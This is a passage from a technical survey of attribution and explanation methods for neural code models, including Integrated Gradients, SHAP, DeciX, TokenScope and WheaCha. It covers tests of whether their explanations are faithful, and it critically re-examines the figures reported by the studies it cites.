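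Integrated Gradients has a different problem, at the bottom of its ranking. It places all the wheat tokens in the top 90% for only 23 to 30% of programs, so in most programs at least one is in the bottom tenth. This is worse than a random ranking, which would place all of an eight-token wheat in the top 90% about 43% of the time (0.9⁸), or slightly less in a short method. Negative scores might explain the result, because a ranking from highest to lowest places a token with a strong negative influence last.

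The test also treats Wang and colleagues' definition as the ground truth. They acknowledge that the poor results were to be expected, since attribution methods measure importance by different criteria. In their `addItem` example, the wheat is `mItems.add()`, and Integrated Gradients gives its five highest scores to `List`, `position`, `log`, `mItems` and `size`. They count this as a complete miss, apparently because the score for `mItems` belongs to another occurrence of the name. But a method that averages over many partial programs should give some credit to the `log` line, which is sufficient on its own even though it is not part of the wheat. The ranking and the wheat therefore partly reflect different definitions of importance in this example.

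### Subtokens, tree nodes and baselines

Pre-trained models split long identifiers into subtokens, so `savedInstanceState` may have three or more scores. *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?* (2024) applies SHAP to six models that summarize Java methods, and averages the subtoken scores within each syntax-tree token. If a name's three subtokens score 0.6, 0 and 0, their average is 0.2, which ranks the name below a keyword with 0.3. Summing them would rank the name first. Summing preserves the total but tends to favor long names, because they have more subtokens to add up. The study also ignores the sign of SHAP's scores, so a token that makes a summary word less likely counts as much as one that makes it more likely.

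For models that take trees as input, the choice of features is not obvious. *A Comparison of Code Embeddings and Beyond* (2021) applies Integrated Gradients to several architectures. The features are tokens for a recurrent network and a transformer, leaves and inner nodes for tree-based models, and the tokens on paths for code2vec and code2seq. The study maps the results back to the source code and highlights the top 60% of tokens. This makes different models easier to compare visually, but highlighting most of the program does little to narrow down the cause of a prediction.

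If a tool scores groups of tokens directly, the groups should at least match the programming language's grammar. *Code quality assessment using transformers* (2023) uses SHAP to explain why a version of CodeBERT rates a Java method as bad. The highest-scoring group, at 0.136, is `entrySet()) {`, which contains the end of a call, the end of a loop header and the start of the loop's body. Another group starts with the loop's closing brace and continues with `cl.clear()`. A programmer can't tell from these scores whether the call or the loop led to the bad rating.

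Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, argue that developers don't reason one token at a time, and score units such as method signatures and code blocks instead. This also takes less computation, because eight units have only 256 subsets. But a unit's score is not simply the sum of its tokens' scores. If a model needs three tokens, each has a Shapley value of ⅓. If the tool treats a statement containing two of them as a single unit, that statement gets ½, not ⅔. Programs with the same tokens can therefore get different explanations depending on how the tool groups the tokens.

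Integrated Gradients also needs a baseline, and no program is obviously neutral. Wang and colleagues follow the usual practice of setting every token's or node's numbers to zero. For graph models such as seq-GNN, this presumably leaves the edges in place, so the baseline would still contain the program's structure. f(x′) would then include any effect of the structure alone, and that effect would not be credited to any token. Using an empty method as the baseline could produce a different ranking.

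Sarpong and Commey show how much the baseline matters with the product x₁x₂. If the baseline already contains the first token, the scores change from ½ and ½ to 0 and 1. For the detector that needs both tokens, comparing the function with a version that calls `gets` but not `strcpy` would give `strcpy` all the credit. Both sets of scores are correct for their baselines. For a bug detector, a repaired version of the same function may be a more useful baseline than zeros, because the scores would then explain why the model predicts "bug" rather than "no bug" for this code.

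### From salient tokens to clusters of representations

A high score for `<` does not show how the model interprets the symbol. The `<` could be a comparison operator, the start of a type argument in a Java declaration such as `List<String>`, or part of the PHP opening tag `<?`. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) try to resolve this ambiguity by examining the model's internal vectors.

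The CoCoA method starts from 30,000 code snippets. It records the vector that the model computes for each token in context, then sorts the vectors into 350 groups with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm. In some of CodeBERT's groups, the tokens share a spelling pattern, such as variable names that end in 1. In others, they share a grammatical role, such as `public`, `private` and `protected`, or a related purpose, such as `abs`, `max`, `floor` and `pow`. In 328 of the pre-trained model's 350 groups, at least 90% of the tokens had the same syntactic label. After the model was trained to recognise programming languages, the number fell to 295.

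To explain a prediction, CoCoA applies Integrated Gradients and selects the top tokens that together account for half of the total attribution. A small classifier assigns each token's vector to a group, and a language model describes that group in words. If `<` falls into a group with `>`, `==` and `!=`, the model probably represents it as a comparison.

Three researchers judged such explanations for predictions of a snippet's programming language. The most important token was enough to explain the prediction in 24.3% of cases. In another 37.0%, it was not enough but the group helped. Neither was satisfactory in the remaining 39%. The judges agreed moderately well (Fleiss' κ was 0.58 for the token and 0.53 for the group, where 1 is perfect agreement).

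This is evidence that the explanations are plausible. The judges saw the prediction and a written description of the group, and a fluent description can make an arbitrary token seem meaningful. The study does not test whether the model's prediction depends on the group. One test would be to move the vector for `<` from the comparison group towards the PHP group and see whether the predicted language changes.

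Errors in Integrated Gradients' token selection also carry over to CoCoA. Sharma and colleagues note that attribution methods tend to favour syntactic tokens, and that the scores were unstable when the task was detecting compilation errors. Before clustering, they removed the most frequent tokens, such as `int`, `{` and `;`, because these formed large, uninformative groups. If Integrated Gradients selects one of those tokens, the classifier has to assign it to a group of other tokens.

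## Finding the influential input of models that write code

Attention weights, gradients and Shapley values all explain a single output, such as a label or a method name. When a model writes code, its earlier output also becomes part of its input. A programmer may want to know why the model chose a certain token, why it wrote a certain line, or why the finished program fails its tests, and the influential parts of the prompt can differ for each question.

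### Five choices behind every score

Suppose a programmer asks for a function that returns the larger of two numbers, and the model writes this:

```
def larger(a, b): return a if a > b else b
```

A tool that scores everything before the `>` might give most of the credit to `larger`, a name the model wrote itself, while a tool that scores only the prompt can't give `larger` any credit. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that such scores have no fixed meaning until the researcher specifies five things.

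| To specify | Options in the example |
|---|---|
| Model score | the probability of `>`, its logarithm, or the raw number (logit) behind it |
| What stays fixed | the code before `>`, or nothing |
| Output | `>`, the line, or the whole function |
| Generation process | left to right, or filling in a masked text over several rounds |
| Eligible features | the prompt, or the prompt and the code written so far |

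If the code written so far can also receive scores, the scores explain the model's next step. They don't show how much the prompt mattered, and Nguyen calls reading them as if they did the self-attribution fallacy. One remedy is to keep the earlier code fixed and score only the prompt, but this can still underrate the prompt. For example, the word "larger" in the request may get little credit for `>` because the function's name already gives the model that information.

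Scoring the prompt against the whole function avoids this problem. If x is the prompt and y₁ to y_T are the generated tokens, the score is

log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

The total now includes the name `larger` as a term, so it counts the prompt's influence on that name. This suits a programmer who wants to know which words influenced the function, but the total doesn't show which line each word affected.

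Nguyen measured how much these choices matter by applying Integrated Gradients to a model with about 7 billion parameters answering 120 general-knowledge questions. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total attribution, the question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and the tokens that mark the parts of a chat the rest. When Nguyen excluded the earlier output from attribution, the ranking of the prompt tokens changed considerably (rank correlation 0.63). Attributing a token's log-probability instead of its probability changed the ranking even more (0.47). The answers had at most 16 tokens, so the model's own output would probably receive a larger share in a generated function of several hundred tokens.

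The model's architecture also affects the accuracy of Integrated Gradients. The scores should add up to the change in output between the baseline and the real input, but this model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and the selection can change abruptly along the path between the two inputs. With 200 steps, the sum of the scores was off by a median of 47%. Keeping the selection fixed reduced the error to 17%.

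A tool can't determine from token probabilities whether a program passes its tests. It has to change the prompt, have the model write a new program and run that program. Nguyen distinguishes writing a new answer from scoring the original answer against a changed prompt. The difference is large for code because many different programs can pass the same tests.

### Code rationales

*Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (2021) defines a rationale as the smallest part of the context from which the model would predict the same next token, which makes it a minimum sufficient set. Finding this set exactly takes too long, so the method approximates it by starting with no context and adding tokens, unlike program reduction, which deletes parts of the full input.

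1. Start with an empty context.
2. Try adding each remaining token, and keep the one that gives the highest probability to the token being explained.
3. Repeat until that token is the model's top prediction.

If rₖ is the rationale after k steps and wₜ the token to explain, each step computes

rₖ₊₁ = rₖ ∪ {argmaxⱼ P(wₜ | rₖ ∪ {j})}.

This search can go wrong when tokens affect the output only in combination. For the detector that needs both `gets` and `strcpy`, neither token raises the output alone, so the first choice would be arbitrary. This should be less common with language models because they produce graded probabilities, but it is still possible.

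A model trained on complete text may also behave erratically when it sees only three scattered tokens. Most deletion-based tools don't try to tackle this out-of-distribution problem directly. The method does, by fine-tuning the model on contexts with randomly missing tokens. But the explanation then describes the fine-tuned model, which may rely on different tokens from the original.

*Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (Khati, Velasco and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to code in a framework called CodeQ. The framework assigns each token in a rationale to a category, such as loops, punctuation or nouns, and pools the results over many outputs. The paper's main model, codeparrot-small, has 110 million parameters and completes Python code. It received 100 prompts in each of four versions, from a signature with a truncated body to a description in English alone, and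 continued each version 30 times, for a total of 12,000 outputs.

Khati and colleagues conclude that the model relies on shallow syntax and has a limited understanding of program logic. Across 30 rounds on prompts with a truncated body, an average of 117,000 rationale tokens per round were in expressions and 69,000 in identifiers, but only 328 were in conditionals and 261 in loops. The largest category, with 180,000 tokens, was "errors", presumably code that the parser could not fit into a tree because the function was incomplete.

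These counts don't support the conclusion, because loops and conditionals are also rare in the code itself. To show a preference, the researchers would have to divide each count by the number of tokens of that category in the context. In their table, the median probability for a rationale token was higher for loops (0.092) and conditionals (0.070) than for punctuation (0.058), which could mean the opposite is true. Some of the strongest links between categories also rest on little data. Exceptions had an influence of 0.647 on punctuation, but exception tokens appeared in rationales only about 43 times per round.

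Khati and colleagues justify pooling with two statistics. The first is a rise in the median probability from less than 0.012 for tokens to between 0.06 and 0.07 for most categories. But grouping can't raise the median that much. If nearly every category has a median of about 0.06, the median for all their tokens together must also be about 0.06, so the two figures must come from different sets of numbers.

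The second statistic is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a distribution is, which fell by 46 to 52% after grouping. Merging items can never increase entropy, so random groups would have reduced it too. The reported values, between 9.7 and 10, are also too high, because a distribution over the paper's 30 categories can have at most log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits. Grouping may well make explanations easier to read, but these calculations are not evidence that it reveals how the model reasons.

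The results for a second model, BART-large (400 million parameters), are easier to accept. It wrote tests for 1,000 Java methods. The method under test had an average influence of 0.5, method signatures 0.22, the class 0.14 and the class's fields 0.006. A programmer might use these figures to decide what to leave out of a long prompt, though the researchers didn't check whether leaving out the fields made the tests worse.

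Of 37 researchers and students asked about CodeQ's explanations, 84% agreed that the tool would help them interpret a model's output, but only 52% found its tree-based graphics easy to read. The participants saw no competing tool.

### DeciX

*DeciX* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats the model as a black box. It changes the prompt at random and looks for regularities in how the output changes.

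1. Make 500 copies of the prompt, each with 20% of its tokens replaced by random ones, and run the model on all of them.
2. For every copy, record which input tokens are still there and which output tokens stayed the same, as ones and zeros.
3. For each output token, fit a formula that predicts from these records whether it stays the same.
4. Pass the credit that went to earlier output tokens back to the prompt.

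The formula in step 3 is a logistic regression. For output token k it is

P(yₖ stays) ≈ σ(Σⱼ θₖⱼ xⱼ + ωₖ yₖ₋₁),

where xⱼ is 1 if input token j is still there, yₖ₋₁ is 1 if the previous output token is unchanged, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Step 4 then divides ωₖ among the input tokens in proportion to their weights for the previous output token:

θₖⱼ ← θₖⱼ + ωₖ · θₖ₋₁,ⱼ / Σₚ θₖ₋₁,ₚ

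In one example, the model DeepAPI receives an English description that mentions a "resource id" and produces the call `Resources.getQuantityText`. Before step 4, DeciX attributes `getQuantityText` mostly to `Resources`, which the model had just written. Step 4 shifts some of that credit to the words "resource" and "id" in the description. If ωₖ were 2 and `Resources` had weights of 3 for "resource" and 1 for "id", the two words would gain 1.5 and 0.5. DeciX therefore traces the output back to the prompt while still accounting for what the model had already written.

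The correction is crude, however. The formula includes only the previous output token, although Chen and colleagues describe a graph that connects all output tokens. In code, a variable name can matter fifty tokens later. The division is also unstable when weights have different signs. With weights of 3 and −2, the two words would gain 6 and −4.

Chen and colleagues tested DeciX on three models. They measured how concise its explanations are by removing the highest-scoring tokens one by one until the output changed.

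| Model | Task | DeciX | SHAP | Random order | Time for DeciX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAPI | API calls from English | 2.6 tokens | 4.4 | 4.1 | 2.8 s |
| CodeBERT | Java to C# | 11.5 tokens | 12.4 | 13.4 | 122 s |
| PyGPT2 | Python completion | 5.6 tokens | 8.0 | 9.1 | 24 s |

Two white-box methods did slightly better than DeciX on the two models they could handle. SHAP's poor results are less informative than they look, because the researchers gave SHAP and the similar method LIME the arbitrary ID numbers of tokens in the vocabulary, as if tokens 64 and 65 had related meanings. Both methods normally use the presence or absence of words as input, as DeciX does.

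In an ablation, the researchers masked between 10 and 90% of DeepAPI's input, starting with the highest-scoring tokens, and measured the share of output tokens that stayed the same (lower is better). The average was 20% for DeciX, 21% without step 4, and 33% when DeciX used token numbers instead of recording whether each token was present. Most of DeciX's advantage therefore comes from encoding tokens as present or absent, which was already standard for text. Step 4, which passes credit back through the output and was designed for code generation, made little difference.

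The tests also suggest that some outputs have no short explanation. Given only the most important half of the input, PyGPT2 reproduced 69% of its output tokens, but CodeBERT reproduced only 20% of its translation. This makes sense because translation requires almost every token of the original. However, the measure exaggerates the change because it compares outputs position by position, so one extra token near the start shifts everything after it and can make a nearly identical program look completely different.

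DeciX needs only the output text, so Chen and colleagues could also run it on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API, where it again beat the other black-box methods. *Benchmarking and Explaining Large Language Model-based Code Generation* (2023) also addresses the problem that most people use these models through an API and can't see their internals. It looks for causal relations between properties of the prompt and the resulting code.

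### TokenScope

*TokenScope* (Esmaeili, 2026) presents an interactive tool that displays what a model computes while it writes. For each token, the tool records the probability, the rank among all candidates, the most likely alternatives, and three measures of uncertainty. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the token's probability, entropy covers the whole distribution of candidates, and margin is the gap between the top two probabilities. If `return` has a probability of 0.50, the margin is 0.02 when `print` is next at 0.48, and 0.49 when the next candidate has 0.01.

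TokenScope also records attention. Its "attention mass" is meant to show how strongly a token influences the ones that come after it. For attention head h, token i and a sequence of N tokens, it is

AM_h(i) = 1/(N − 1) · Σⱼ A_h(j, i), with j running from i + 1 to N,

where A_h(j, i) is the attention that token j pays to token i. Esmaeili describes this as an average over all later tokens, but the formula always divides by N − 1, however many later tokens there are. In a sequence of 101 tokens, suppose the first token receives a weight of 0.02 from each of the 100 that follow, and token 91 receives 0.2 from each of the last ten. Both have an attention mass of 0.02, although the average for token 91 is ten times as high. Dividing by N − i would remove this bias towards early tokens.

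Because a single token is often too small a unit, the tool can group these values by expression, statement, line or block. It parses the generated code into a syntax tree and matches tokens to the tree's nodes. If a token overlaps several nodes, the tool assigns it to the one with the highest preset priority, so a name takes precedence over a bracket. The parser handles only Python so far and may fail on incomplete code.

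TokenScope also lets users replace any generated token and have the model continue from there. In one example, a small Qwen model writes a sorting function from the prompt `def sort(l):`, and the user changes `return` to `print`. TokenScope shows both versions in a branching diagram. If the model always picks the most likely token, any later difference must come from the replacement. Branching is therefore the only part of TokenScope that tests causes, though it tests the effect of tokens in the output, not tokens in the prompt.

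The other displays show signals that may or may not be related to the causes of the model's output. A low probability shows where the model was uncertain but not why, and attention has the weaknesses described earlier. Esmaeili reports no test of whether the highlighted tokens or lines influence the output, so users should treat them as starting points for investigation.

### Critical tokens in repository-level generation

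When a model writes a function for an existing project, it needs the project's names and conventions, but the project's code is often too long to fit in the prompt. A common solution is to search the repository once and add the most relevant snippets to the prompt before the model starts writing. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Critical Token-Aware Retrieval for Repository-Level Code Generation*, argue that a few decisions during writing need their own search.

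In one example from Duan and colleagues, a function should remove the oldest item from a cache. The correct code begins by calling `next` to get the oldest key, but the model writes `self` at that position, and everything after it follows the wrong plan. They call this a critical token, meaning one that the model tends to get wrong and whose errors seriously affect the code that follows.

These are positions in the output. Finding them shows when the model needs more input, not which part of the input influenced it.

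To label critical tokens, the researchers ran models on 1,203 functions from 102 repositories. They corrected the model after every mistake so that one error would not affect the next prediction. A token counts as critical if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- the model's top prediction differs from the real code
- the entropy of the prediction is above 0.8
- the five highest attention weights it receives from later tokens average more than 0.05

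Across four models, between 5.1 and 10.6% of tokens met at least one condition. Meeting one is enough for a token to be labelled, although the definition requires both a likely error and a serious effect. The conditions rarely overlapped, and in one model only 0.02% of tokens met all three. Most labelled tokens were therefore either hard to predict or strongly attended to, not both. A mismatch may not be an error either, since a programmer can call a variable `res` or `result`. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions are only proxies.

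They then trained small classifiers to recognise critical tokens from the model's internal vectors. If all the classifiers agree that a token is critical, the tool, ACTOR, searches the repository again with the code written so far and has the model generate the token again. The table shows how often the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder solved a task at the first attempt on CoderEval, a set of 230 Python tasks.

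| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One search before writing | 15.7% |
| RepoCoder (searches again after a full draft) | 18.7% |
| ACTOR | 20.0% |
| ACTOR without the critical-token step | 17.0% |
| ACTOR, labels without the entropy condition | 16.1% |
| ACTOR, labels without the attention condition | 14.1% |
| ACTOR, labels without the mismatch condition | 12.4% |

The gain over RepoCoder is three tasks (46 against 43), which could easily be chance because the models sampled their answers at random. Larger models gained more in some settings. For instance, CodeLlama-7B solved 35.7% of the tasks within five attempts, compared with 30.9% for the best alternative.

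More surprisingly, the last three rows show that removing any one of the conditions made ACTOR perform worse than switching off the critical-token step altogether. Searching again at badly chosen positions apparently hurts performance, perhaps because the new snippets replace useful ones. This suggests that the choice of positions matters, but not that these tokens decide whether a program works. To test whether they do, researchers could replace critical and ordinary tokens with their second-best alternatives, let the model finish, and compare how often the programs pass. TokenScope's branching already replaces one token at a time and lets the model continue.

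### The cost of explaining a long prompt

The methods in the SIVAND study were short, but a prompt that includes files from a repository can easily have 10,000 tokens. In the worst case, ddmin would then need m² + 3m = 100,030,000 tests, which would take more than three years at one second each. In the best case, it would need fewer than 30. The actual number depends largely on what has to stay the same. If the model must write exactly the same function, almost every deletion will fail, and the search will approach the worst case. If the new function only has to pass the same tests, the prompt may shrink quickly, but the user may learn little from what remains. The Qwen model could write a sorting function from `def sort(l):` alone, so the search would delete a long description of sorting.

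Deleting larger units requires much less computation. If each unit has g tokens, the quadratic part of the formula shrinks by a factor of g².

| Unit | Number of units | Worst case | Time at one second per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 10,000 | 100,030,000 | 3.2 years |
| Line of 10 tokens | 1,000 | 1,003,000 | 11.6 days |
| Function of 100 tokens | 100 | 10,300 | 2.9 hours |
| File of 500 tokens | 20 | 460 | 8 minutes |

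A search can also start with large units and refine the result. Suppose five of the 100 functions remain after the first stage, and they contain 50 lines. Searching those lines takes at most 2,650 tests. If five lines remain, searching their 50 tokens takes at most another 2,650. The three stages together take at most 15,600 tests, or a little over four hours, and the result is still 1-minimal at the level of tokens. As with any ddmin search, the result won't include an alternative clue deleted at an early stage.

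Attribution methods avoid the quadratic worst case but must repeat at least part of the computation for every output token. Khati and colleagues chose rationales partly because they consider KernelSHAP too slow, at about 2p + 2,048 runs for p tokens. For a prompt of 500 tokens, that is 3,048 runs, and a rationale takes fewer only if it is very short. A rationale of seven tokens takes 500 + 499 + … + 494 = 3,479 runs, and their own example for the token `else` has at least seven.

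DeciX always makes 500 altered copies, which takes little compute but is too few for a long prompt. With 10,000 input tokens, its formula has more than 10,000 unknown weights to fit from only 500 observations, so countless sets of weights would fit equally well. Replacing whole functions instead of tokens would reduce the number of weights to about 100.

### Which tools work through an API

What a user can run also depends on what the model's provider reveals.

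| Tool | Access it needs | Work for a prompt of 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction with ddmin | output text | up to 100 million runs, or about 10,000 with 100 larger units |
| Leave-one-out deletion | output text, or token probabilities for graded scores | 10,001 runs |
| DeciX | output text | 500 altered copies, too few for single tokens |
| Code rationales | weights, for the fine-tuning | about 100,000 runs per output token for a rationale of ten tokens |
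| Integrated Gradients | weights | one forward and backward pass per step and output token |
| TokenScope | token probabilities and attention weights | one generation |
| ACTOR | internal vectors | one generation with extra searches |

Token probabilities make black-box methods more precise and reduce the compute they need. A tool with access to these probabilities can calculate in a single pass how likely the model is to produce the original function from a shortened prompt. If the tool sees only text, it has to have the model generate the whole function again and compare the two versions.

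Text alone is also less reliable when the model samples its output. If a model passes the tests in 70% of its attempts with the full prompt, one failure after a deletion is weak evidence that the deleted part mattered. Reduction is especially prone to error because it never restores a deleted part, so after one lucky success it can permanently remove something the model usually needs. Running each prompt ten times would make such errors less likely, but the three-stage search would then take 156,000 runs instead of 15,600.

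## Testing whether extracted features describe the model

Most of the tools described so far return an answer for any program, even if that answer is wrong. SIVAND always produces a reduced program, and Integrated Gradients scores every token. To check these answers, researchers keep, remove or rename the selected tokens and measure how the prediction changes.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores

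Suppose a tool selects a set of tokens R from a program x, and p is the probability of the label that the model predicted for the full program. Two scores are common:

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

DeYoung and colleagues introduced the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores for language tasks in 2020, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026). The scores are graded versions of the tests for sufficient and necessary feature sets. A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score but, confusingly, a low sufficiency score, because the model should lose little probability when it sees only the selected tokens.

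For example, suppose a model predicts the method name "swap" with a probability of 0.90. With only the selected tokens the probability is 0.85, and without them it is 0.30. The sufficiency score is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, so the selected tokens are nearly enough on their own. The comprehensiveness score is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, so removing them cuts the probability by two thirds.

These scores don't show whether the label changed. Among thousands of possible names, "swap" could still be the top prediction at 0.30.

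Both scores also depend on how much of the program a tool selects. Selecting the whole program gives a perfect sufficiency score of 0 and usually a very high comprehensiveness score, so a fair comparison needs selections of equal size. DeYoung and colleagues average each score over selections of the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. That works for long texts, but 1% of a 76-token method is less than one token. A random selection of the same size is a useful control because it shows how much of a score is due to size alone.

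Together, the two scores distinguish alternative clues from clues that work only in combination, as reduction combined with a removal test does. The scores for the detector that depends only on `gets` and `strcpy` are as follows.

| Selected tokens (sufficiency, comprehensiveness) | Either token is enough | The detector needs both |
|---|---|---|
| `gets` | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| `gets` and `strcpy` | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

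If both scores are low, another part of the program can substitute for the selected tokens, and if both are high, the prediction also depends on something else.

### The renaming test

Rabin and colleagues checked the label-specific key features from their study of SIVAND-Perses, the grammar-guided reducer, by renaming variables. They took correctly named Java methods and created each candidate by replacing every occurrence of one variable with `var`, then ran the model on it. They did this first for all variables, then only for those on the list of key features, then for those left in the reduced programs. The table shows how many candidates changed the prediction.

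| Reduction | Model | Methods | All variables | Key variables only | Reduced programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta debugging | code2vec | 328 | 135 of 1,148 (12%) | 107 of 722 (15%) | 117 of 379 (31%) |
| Delta debugging | code2seq | 287 | 109 of 836 (13%) | 102 of 530 (19%) | 134 of 267 (50%) |
| Perses | code2vec | 320 | 97 of 911 (11%) | 58 of 320 (18%) | 118 of 253 (47%) |
| Perses | code2seq | 280 | 93 of 658 (14%) | 80 of 211 (38%) | 104 of 160 (65%) |

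For code2seq with Perses, renaming only the key variables used 211 of the 658 candidates and produced 80 of the 93 changed predictions. The other 447 candidates produced 13 changes, a rate of 3% compared with 38% for key variables. Restricting renaming to key variables was less useful for code2vec, where 320 of the 911 candidates produced 58 of the 97 changes. Renaming other variables still changed the prediction 7% of the time, compared with 18% for key variables.

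With the key variables, the misprediction rate rises by about ten percentage points, but the number of changed predictions falls from 434 to 347 over the four rows. Rabin and colleagues inaccurately describe this as 10% more mispredictions with 50% fewer candidates.

This is good evidence because the test uses complete methods that still do the same thing after renaming. If the prediction changes, it must have depended on the name. But the test covers only variables, so it provides no evidence about `void`, `super` or `Override`, which make up much of the Perses lists for code2seq. Those lists contain just five variable names (`args`, `o`, `obj`, `result` and `prime`), so the 211 candidates presumably all rename one of these.

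The study also lacks a simple control. A list of the most common variable names for each label, compiled without program reduction, might have done just as well. The results also don't show that Perses finds better features than delta debugging. The "all variables" column doesn't depend on the reduction technique, yet its figures differ between Perses and delta debugging, so the researchers must have used different samples of methods.

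### Why 65% is weaker evidence

The highest rate in the table comes from renaming variables in reduced programs. For code2seq with Perses, 104 of 160 candidates changed the prediction. However, a high rate follows almost directly from the procedure. Perses deletes code until any further deletion would change the label or break the grammar, so the reduced program has little other code left to support the original prediction.

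The abstract reports adversarial examples "for up to 65% of the input programs", but the 65% is a share of renamed candidates, not of input programs. Even if each of the 104 changed predictions came from a different method, they would cover only 37% of the 280 methods. An attacker would also have to fool the model on the complete method. Renaming key variables there changed 80 predictions, which cover at most 29% of the methods.

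In 56 of code2seq's 160 cases and 135 of code2vec's 253, the model's prediction stayed the same after a variable in the reduced program lost its name. The name was therefore not a key feature in these cases, even though reduction had left it in. The model may have needed only the presence of a parameter, or Perses may have kept the variable because the grammar required it. Removing these names would have made the lists of key features more accurate.

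### The out-of-distribution objection

More generally, reduced programs are out-of-distribution, so a model's prediction for one may show how it handles unusual inputs rather than which features it uses in ordinary programs.

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) found this problem in language tasks by deleting words from texts while the model's prediction stayed the same. People struggled to make the prediction from the remaining words, but the models remained highly confident. The paper attributes this to overconfidence, especially on inputs outside the training distribution. Training does not teach the models to lower their confidence when an input stops making sense. The search can therefore delete a word that mattered, such as "Broncos" in the paper's example, and end with a nearly random result.

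SIVAND's results fit this account, because the models' confidence usually stayed high during reduction. But Rabin and colleagues did not ask people to name the reduced methods, so their study repeats only the confidence half of the language result. Some reduced programs are also easy for a programmer to interpret, such as `void f(String args) { }` for `main`.

The objection is probably more serious for models with few labels. A bug detector may output "no bug" for almost any fragment, but a model that chooses among thousands of names is much less likely to predict `onCreate` by accident. The objection also applies to comprehensiveness. When a tool removes tokens, the probability can fall because the program now looks odd, even if the tokens carried no useful information.

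However, a fragment that looks like nonsense to people can be a real feature of the data. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found that image classifiers made confident predictions on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, with 95% of an image masked, even though people could recognise nothing in the remaining pixels. On ImageNet, a larger collection, border pixels alone were enough both to train a classifier and to test it. Retraining is a natural reply to the objection because borders are familiar inputs to a classifier trained only on borders, and it can succeed only if they carry information about the label.

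### Remove and retrain

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). For images, it works as follows.

1. Use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new model with the same architecture on the altered training images.
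4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The new model was trained on images with such gaps, so unfamiliarity no longer explains a drop in accuracy. A drop should mean that the removed pixels carried information the model can't get elsewhere in the image. In a test on artificial data, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and the removal reached the informative ones. The drawback is the amount of training required, since the researchers trained five models for every combination of attribution method and share of removed pixels.

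ROAR can also miss features that the original model uses. Suppose every vulnerable function in a dataset contains both `gets` and `strcpy`, and the detector relies only on `gets`. If an attribution method correctly ranks `gets` first, ROAR removes it and trains a new detector, which learns to use `strcpy` instead. The new detector's accuracy doesn't fall, so the correct explanation scores badly. The 2018 paper acknowledges that when features are completely redundant, accuracy might not fall until all of them are removed. Redundancy is common in code, where a variable's name appears at its declaration and again at every use.

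ROAR therefore tests what a model could learn from the remaining data, which isn't always what the original model learned. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports another weakness, a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR's results. If blurry attribution maps score better regardless of what they highlight, a good score isn't enough to show that a method found the right pixels. The equivalent of blur for tokens isn't obvious.

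### WheaCha's retraining check

Wang and colleagues adapted the idea to test the wheat, WheaCha's smallest sufficient and necessary set. They compared explanations from the original model and a model trained on fragments, whereas ROAR compares accuracy before and after retraining. If HuoYan, the tool that searches for wheat, finds the same wheat in both models, the unfamiliarity of the fragments can't have produced it.

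To create the training data, the researchers reduced programs from the original training sets to a few statements, then randomly deleted or replaced expressions in them. Each fragment started with the label of the program it came from. Two people then judged by intuition whether the label suited the fragment. If both thought it did, the fragment kept its label. Otherwise it received a new label absent from the original data. For every approved fragment, they added a rejected one.

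The researchers recruited 458 students and 84 professional developers, and added about 337,000 fragments to Java-small's 665,000 training programs and 1.1 million to Java-med's 3 million. Across all datasets, people judged about 1.9 million fragments twice each, an average of more than 7,000 judgements per person. The retrained models were very slightly more accurate than the originals.

The table shows how often each tool gave the same explanation before and after retraining, and how often it gave an entirely different one. In the remaining cases, the two explanations came from the same piece of code but differed in detail.

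| Model and dataset | WheaCha: same | WheaCha: different | SIVAND: same | SIVAND: different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec, Java-small | 92.5% | 3.9% | 46.2% | 29.9% |
| code2vec, Java-med | 96.8% | 0.8% | 37.8% | 31.4% |
| seq-GNN, Java-small | 94.8% | 3.1% | 44.9% | 22.6% |
| seq-GNN, Java-med | 97.3% | 1.0% | 41.2% | 29.3% |
| GGNN, C# | 93.9% | 1.8% | 38.4% | 35.2% |
| CodeBERT, CodeSearchNet | 96.5% | 1.3% | 41.9% | 21.4% |

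Wang and colleagues conclude that WheaCha is valid despite the out-of-distribution problem and that SIVAND has a fundamental flaw. They suggest that the original models could handle fragments because they had learned only local patterns, so fragments resembled what they had learned. Entirely different wheat was rare and appeared when HuoYan could no longer trim the old wheat as far as before, so that another set became the smallest.

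### What the retraining settles

Training on hundreds of thousands of fragments changed the wheat for at most a few percent of programs. This is strong evidence that wheat does not depend on a model's inexperience with fragments.

But the agreement comes partly from the retraining itself. If people approve `mItems.add();` as a fragment that suits `addItem`, the new model learns to predict `addItem` from calls like it. HuoYan would then probably find such a call sufficient even if the original model had predicted `addItem` from it by chance. Training on randomly chosen fragments, rather than ones HuoYan found, would be a more neutral test.

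The human judgements also mix plausibility into a test of faithfulness, because giving rejected fragments a new label trained the models to prefer features that people find convincing. Wang and colleagues' results don't include the share of fragments that people rejected, which would show whether the natural-language result about nonsensical reduced inputs also holds for code.

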